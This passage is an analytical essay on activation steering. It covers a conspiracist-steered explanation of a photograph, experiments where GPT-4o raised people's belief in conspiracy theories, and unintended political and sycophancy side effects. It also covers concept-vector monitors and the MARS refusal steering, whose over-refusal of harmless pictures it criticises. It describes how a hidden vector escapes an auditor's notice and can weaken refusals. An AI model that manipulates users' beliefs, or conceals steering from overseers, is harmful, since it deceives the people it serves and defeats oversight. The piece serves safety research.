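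These experiments mostly used single words, such as the names of objects, and a stance may be harder for a model to report. To test this, experimenters could ask a steered model, before it writes about the picture, whether anything is pushing it toward a point of view, and which one. If they ask afterwards, they should also have an unsteered copy of the model try to identify the stance from what the steered model wrote. If the copy does equally well, the steered model may have worked out the stance by reading its own text.

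### What a steered account can tell us about belief

When a steered model gives a conspiracist explanation of a picture, that is evidence that the model can produce such an interpretation and that adding the direction is enough to bring it out. Because the experimenters caused the explanation by steering, it isn't evidence of what the model believes without steering.

We can partly test whether the model believes the account while the vector is active. A person who thought NASA had faked the photograph would act on that belief in many situations, not just when telling the story. Experimenters could ask the steered model to write a museum label for the picture, choose its date in a quiz, and estimate the distance between the camera and the Earth. If the model credits the crew of Apollo 17 on the label but accuses NASA in conversation, the accusation is more like a performance. If its answers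 fit the false origin in every task, the vector has created something that works like a belief while it is active.

Even then, the neutral questions would matter, because a model could stick to the false origin in every task and still register each detail of the photograph correctly, just as human conspiracy theorists see the same picture as everyone else. Asking the steered model whether it believes its own account would add little, since the vector would affect that answer too.

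## Harms, side effects and protective uses

A false account of a photograph can mislead people whether or not the model believes it. The researchers behind the Blue Marble case steered models to claim that the COVID vaccine is poisonous and, ScienceBlog reports, to take extreme liberal and conservative positions on subjects such as gun control. These were demonstrations, but a propagandist could do the same. Steering meant only to improve a model's behaviour can also change its opinions.

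### What steering adds to an instruction

Anyone can already tell a model to write propaganda, so the extra risk from steering is whatever it offers beyond such an instruction. One advantage is secrecy, because the vector doesn't appear in the conversation. This matters less for ordinary users, who usually can't see the operator's hidden instructions either, than for an auditor who has all the prompts. The auditor could read an instruction to cast doubt on vaccines and have plain evidence of intent, but would have to test a vector to learn what it does. Fine-tuning a model would conceal the intent equally well, but it takes longer than making a vector.

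Low cost is a weaker advantage. A minute of computing is cheap compared with fine-tuning, but a one-sentence instruction costs almost nothing.

Steering may also be more consistent, because a user can't cancel the vector by telling the model to ignore its instructions, but this needs testing over long conversations. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrected itself under steering, so the effect isn't perfectly steady.

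Whether steering or prompting has the stronger effect depends on the behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared them on many behaviours of language models. Steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did, and it also had a large advantage on power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For identities such as Marie Curie and professions such as doctor, steering scored 40 to 60 points below prompting. A conspiracy theorist is more like an identity, so a propagandist who wants a model to sound like one would probably do better with a prompt. Steering can also make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, beyond what a plain instruction achieves.

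### Whether talking with a model changes beliefs

Several controlled experiments have measured how much a model can change belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. According to Nieman Lab, 2,190 Americans took part, their belief in the theory fell by 20 percent on average, and the effect had not weakened two months later.

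The same ability can also be used to strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Everyone in the analysis started between 25 and 75. Each person then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

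| Model | People | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it, and OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. When the model promoted the theory, people rated its arguments as stronger, their trust in AI rose more, and their belief in conspiracy theories the conversation hadn't covered rose too. But very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first experiment, belief changed by 40 points or more for 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory, compared with 8 percent of those who heard arguments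 for it.

When told to use only true claims, the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of conversations, and belief then fell by 14 points on average. In the rest, it argued for the theory but was less persuasive than before. It still had some effect, because a model can mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Even without the instruction, most of its claims were accurate.

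In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its original level. Because the correction came immediately, we don't know how long the false belief would have lasted without it.

A model's ability to persuade may not depend much on whether people think it is an AI or a human. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the model reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human expert. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and found that short dialogues reduced these beliefs too.

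None of these experiments used steering or tested explanations of pictures. A false story about a real photograph might persuade people more than text alone, or it might persuade them less because they can check it against the photograph. The best argument against worrying about steering in particular is that this kind of harm doesn't require it, since standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories in these experiments when instructed to. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may refuse more often or persuade better.

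### Changes that nobody intended

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured the side effects of steering. (An earlier version of their benchmark was called *SteeringControl*.) They tested three text models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The five steering methods included difference in means and PCA, but not the recursive feature machine. They steered each model toward fewer hallucinations, less bias or, as a test of robustness, fewer refusals, and then measured everything else on 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is:

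- entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)²)

Here yᵢ is the model's score on dataset i without steering, y′ᵢ is its score with steering, and the sum covers the n datasets outside the target. Squaring gives large changes more weight and counts an unintended improvement as much as an unintended decline of the same size. If two scores change by 2 points and a third by 20, the entanglement is about 11.7 points, although the average size of the changes is 8.

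Scores for social behaviours worsened most, by up to 76 percent. These behaviours include sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Average entanglement for social behaviours and moral or political judgement was above 10 percent in Llama and about 5 percent in the other two models. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 percent, so a test of general ability could miss the damage.

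Steering against hallucination can also change a model's political answers. Siu and colleagues asked the models to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning opinions, and found that this steering moved the answers by up to 25 percentage points to the right in some cases and up to 28 to the left in others. Steering against contradictions of the given text moved Gemma left and Llama right. A developer who tested only for hallucinations would have seen an improvement and missed the political change.

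They hypothesize that models store many concepts in overlapping directions. If the cosine between a "hallucination" direction and a political one is 0.1, adding 10 units of the first also adds 1 unit of the second. The sign of the overlap could differ between models, which would explain why the political shifts differ, but they didn't test this.

Developers can reduce the side effects of steering. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that greatly changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. Without this filter, side effects, measured as entanglement, often more than doubled when they steered hallucination or refusal. Conditional steering, which adds the vector only when the prompt resembles the cases it is meant for, often kept the benefit with fewer side effects. But it worked badly for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.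 Even conditional steering against hallucination made Llama more biased and worse at moral judgements.

These results are a reason to measure how the conspiracy theorist vector affects trust in doctors, political opinions and flattery before assuming that it changes only one stance, though they don't show what else it changes.

### When the label is wrong

People who steer a model usually know the vector by its name, which can be a poor description of its effect. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared two behaviours called "sycophancy": agreeing with a user's false factual claims and agreeing with a user's opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors for the two were similar (cosine similarity of 0.84), and each worked about as well on the other behaviour as on its own.

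In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion and factual sycophancy vectors were less interchangeable. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by 19. The factual vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, while the opinion vector changed it by 11. A "sycophancy" vector that works well on opinions can therefore be much less effective at stopping a model from confirming false facts.

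A vector can also be too broad. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often a model agrees with each side of a topic. This distinguishes a sycophantic model, which agrees with whichever side the user takes, from one that rejects a side because it has an opinion. The sycophancy score is the lower of the two agreement rates, so a model that agrees with one side 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent scores 70.

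Steering pushed the model toward disagreement in general, although the vector looks specific because steering had larger effects on topics with higher scores (a correlation of 0.88). "Agreement" would have been a more accurate label, and a developer who subtracted the vector to remove flattery might get a model that is just more contrary. According to the paper, the score may measure how shallow the model's agreement is rather than sycophancy itself.

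Labels are still useful, and the Gemma result shows that a label can stay accurate across related behaviours. But researchers have to check them in each model, including with tests for behaviour the vector should not change. This applies whether they use the vector to read the model or to steer it. A low reading on a "deception" direction would be poor reassurance if the direction covered only one kind of deception.

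### Who can steer a model

Steering requires access to a model's activations while it runs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access. UC San Diego reports that the method might also work on small open models that run on a laptop. Operators of closed models also have access to the activations, but their customers normally don't, so the *Science* researchers couldn't test closed commercial models such as Claude.

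Developers can steer their own closed models. Anthropic steered Claude, which then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A company that builds a service on an open model can also steer it without its users knowing. Many people can therefore steer a model, but those who could quietly influence millions of users are mostly operators of popular services.

An operator can use steering to protect a model against harmful requests from users, but the method does not protect users from a dishonest operator, who can choose not to apply the steering.

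### Reading concepts to flag false or toxic text

A monitor uses concept vectors without changing the model. It projects the model's activations onto one or more of these vectors at each block, and a trained predictor combines the results into a prediction, for example that an answer is probably a hallucination. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

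ScienceBlog reports that such monitors beat every judge model in the *Science* study on six benchmarks for hallucination and toxicity, including GPT-4o and models trained specially for the task. The largest gap in the 2025 version of the research was on a hallucination test, where the monitor scored 93.8 percent and GPT-4o scored 65.2 percent. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is now several generations old, so this comparison doesn't show that a monitor would beat a current judge model.

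The 2025 version also reports F1 scores on three other tests. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the bad cases and most of its alarms are correct. The table shows the best of several monitor variants.

| What the monitor had to detect | Best monitor | GPT-4o | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.85 | 0.13 | none tested |
| Toxic content | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Dishonest content | 0.91 | 0.90 | none tested |

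The monitor's advantage varies widely. For dishonesty, it was almost zero, though GPT-4o may have benefited from the fact that earlier GPT models wrote many of the test answers. For toxicity, a specialised model did slightly better than the monitor. For harmful content, GPT-4o scored so low that it must have missed nearly all the harmful cases. Even if everything it flagged was harmful, it caught only about 7 percent of them. A better prompt might have improved its score.

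All these tests used text. Monitoring for false explanations of pictures would be harder in a further way, because "the oceans are red" can be true of one picture and false of another. A monitor trained on text might still detect that a model is about to make something up, but researchers would have to test it on pictures, including recoloured ones.

### Making vision-language models safer

Developers can also subtract a concept they don't want, such as the conspiracist stance. MIT News reports that the researchers see this as a way to reduce vulnerabilities. Results on text models are mixed. In experiments by Siu and colleagues, steering against bias closed less than 20 percent of the gap to a perfect score, and steering against hallucination worked in some models but barely in others.

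There is more evidence for steering vision-language models away from harmful answers. DACO, the method with a large labelled dictionary, weakens undesirable features in the activations and strengthens desirable ones. Luo and colleagues compared it with a safety prompt and with plain addition and subtraction of vectors. Each cell of the table gives two percentages. The first is the safety score from one judge model on JailBreakV, a collection of attempts to get harmful answers, and the second is accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures.

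| Model | No steering | Safety prompt | Plain vectors | DACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54 / 55 | 62 / 52 | 68 / 44 | 84 / 52 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 20 / 35 | 31 / 33 | 56 / 29 | 80 / 33 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65 / 66 | 76 / 63 | 85 / 53 | 97 / 62 |

DACO improved safety far more than the prompt did and reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Plain vectors reduced accuracy much more. But the safety scores depend on the judge. On another benchmark, the unsteered Qwen model scored 44 percent with one judge and 65 percent with a second. The comparison also leaves out how often the model refuses harmless requests, which usually increases when a model is made more cautious.

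Risk-adaptive steering tries to avoid such side effects by steering only as much as the request requires. Park and Choi (2025), in *Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, use the question "How can I make the item in the image?", which is harmless if the picture shows a chair and dangerous if it shows a bomb. They found that LLaVA-1.5's attention to the object was weak, so its internal representations of the two cases were similar. Adding a short description of the picture to the prompt made the representations easier to tell apart.

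From this expanded prompt, their method computes a risk score r between 0 and 1. It then steers the activation x for the original question:

- x̃ = x + r(u − x)

Here u is the average activation that unsafe text requests produce as the model starts to refuse. The formula moves the original activation x a fraction r of the way to u. Park and Choi report fewer successful attacks on three models with little loss of general ability. A later version, *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), uses the same principle. The defense depends on the risk score, so a harmful picture that gets a low score gets almost no protection.

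D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction derived only from text works on pictures. At first, applying it at one block of Gemma 3 made the model refuse to describe 96 percent of harmless pictures. The activations for all pictures, harmless or not, were skewed toward refusal.

MARS corrects this by averaging the activations for images of random colours, which have no content, and subtracting that average before measuring the projection. It steers only if the corrected activation still points toward refusal, and sets the steering strength from that activation's distance to typical text examples. The table shows the results in percent. The last two columns give accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU.

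| Model | Harmful pictures refused, before | After | Harmless pictures refused, after | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 26.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 35.6 | 24.5 |

This is good evidence that a fairly abstract direction derived from text can be useful on pictures. The direction also carried over to video, raising Qwen3-VL's refusals of unsafe requests from 29 to 88 percent, but InternVL3.5's only from 5 to 12 percent.

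MARS has larger side effects than it first appears. Before steering, no model refused more than 0.5 percent of the harmless pictures. Suppose InternVL3.5 receives 10,000 pictures, of which one in a thousand is harmful. With MARS, it would refuse about 7 of the 10 harmful pictures and about 1,030 harmless ones. Qwen3.5 rarely refused harmless pictures after steering, but it lost almost a third of its accuracy on the exam questions. D'Incà and colleagues describe MARS's over-refusal as modest, which seems too generous.

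An answer that contains a refusal can still be unsafe. D'Incà and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a standard phrase such as "I am sorry". On a set of harmful pictures with unsafe instructions, the steered InternVL3.5 refused 88.3 percent of the time, but a judge model rated only 79.8 percent of its answers safe. So at least 8.5 percent of the answers contained a refusal phrase but were not rated safe.

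A request can be harmful in more than one way. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) points out that steering a text model toward safety in one category may leave harmful content from another. Its method estimates the risk in each category and combines the steering directions based on those estimates.

None of these defences would have stopped the Blue Marble answer, because they detect harmful requests and asking where a photograph came from is harmless. Monitoring for the conspiracist stance, or subtracting its vector, would be more suitable.

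### Whether to publish the code

The *Science* researchers acknowledged the risks of their method but made the code public. According to ScienceBlog, they wanted AI developers to find and fix such weaknesses before someone else exploited them. People can also use the code to build monitors or check the published results.

The argument against publishing steering methods is that it helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one working vector out of the many a developer has to anticipate. Developers can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded, so a fix in the next model leaves the old one exposed. Ready-made code also lets people with little expertise steer a model, which previously took some skill. It isn't clear what a fix would be, because a model has to represent conspiracist thinking in some form to recognise and rebut it, and that may be enough for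 someone to strengthen it.

How much the code adds to the risk depends on what an attacker could do without it. Siu and colleagues defend their own benchmark by arguing that it poses no more risk than earlier publications. That argument is fairly convincing here too, because difference in means, which takes a few lines of code, steers about as well as the recursive feature machine in several comparisons, and for conspiracy theories a written instruction to the model was enough to persuade people. Withholding the code would probably not have delayed a capable attacker much. The objection to releasing the code is stronger for harmful requests that models normally refuse, because a plain instruction fails there and an easy-to-use tool could help an attacker substantially.
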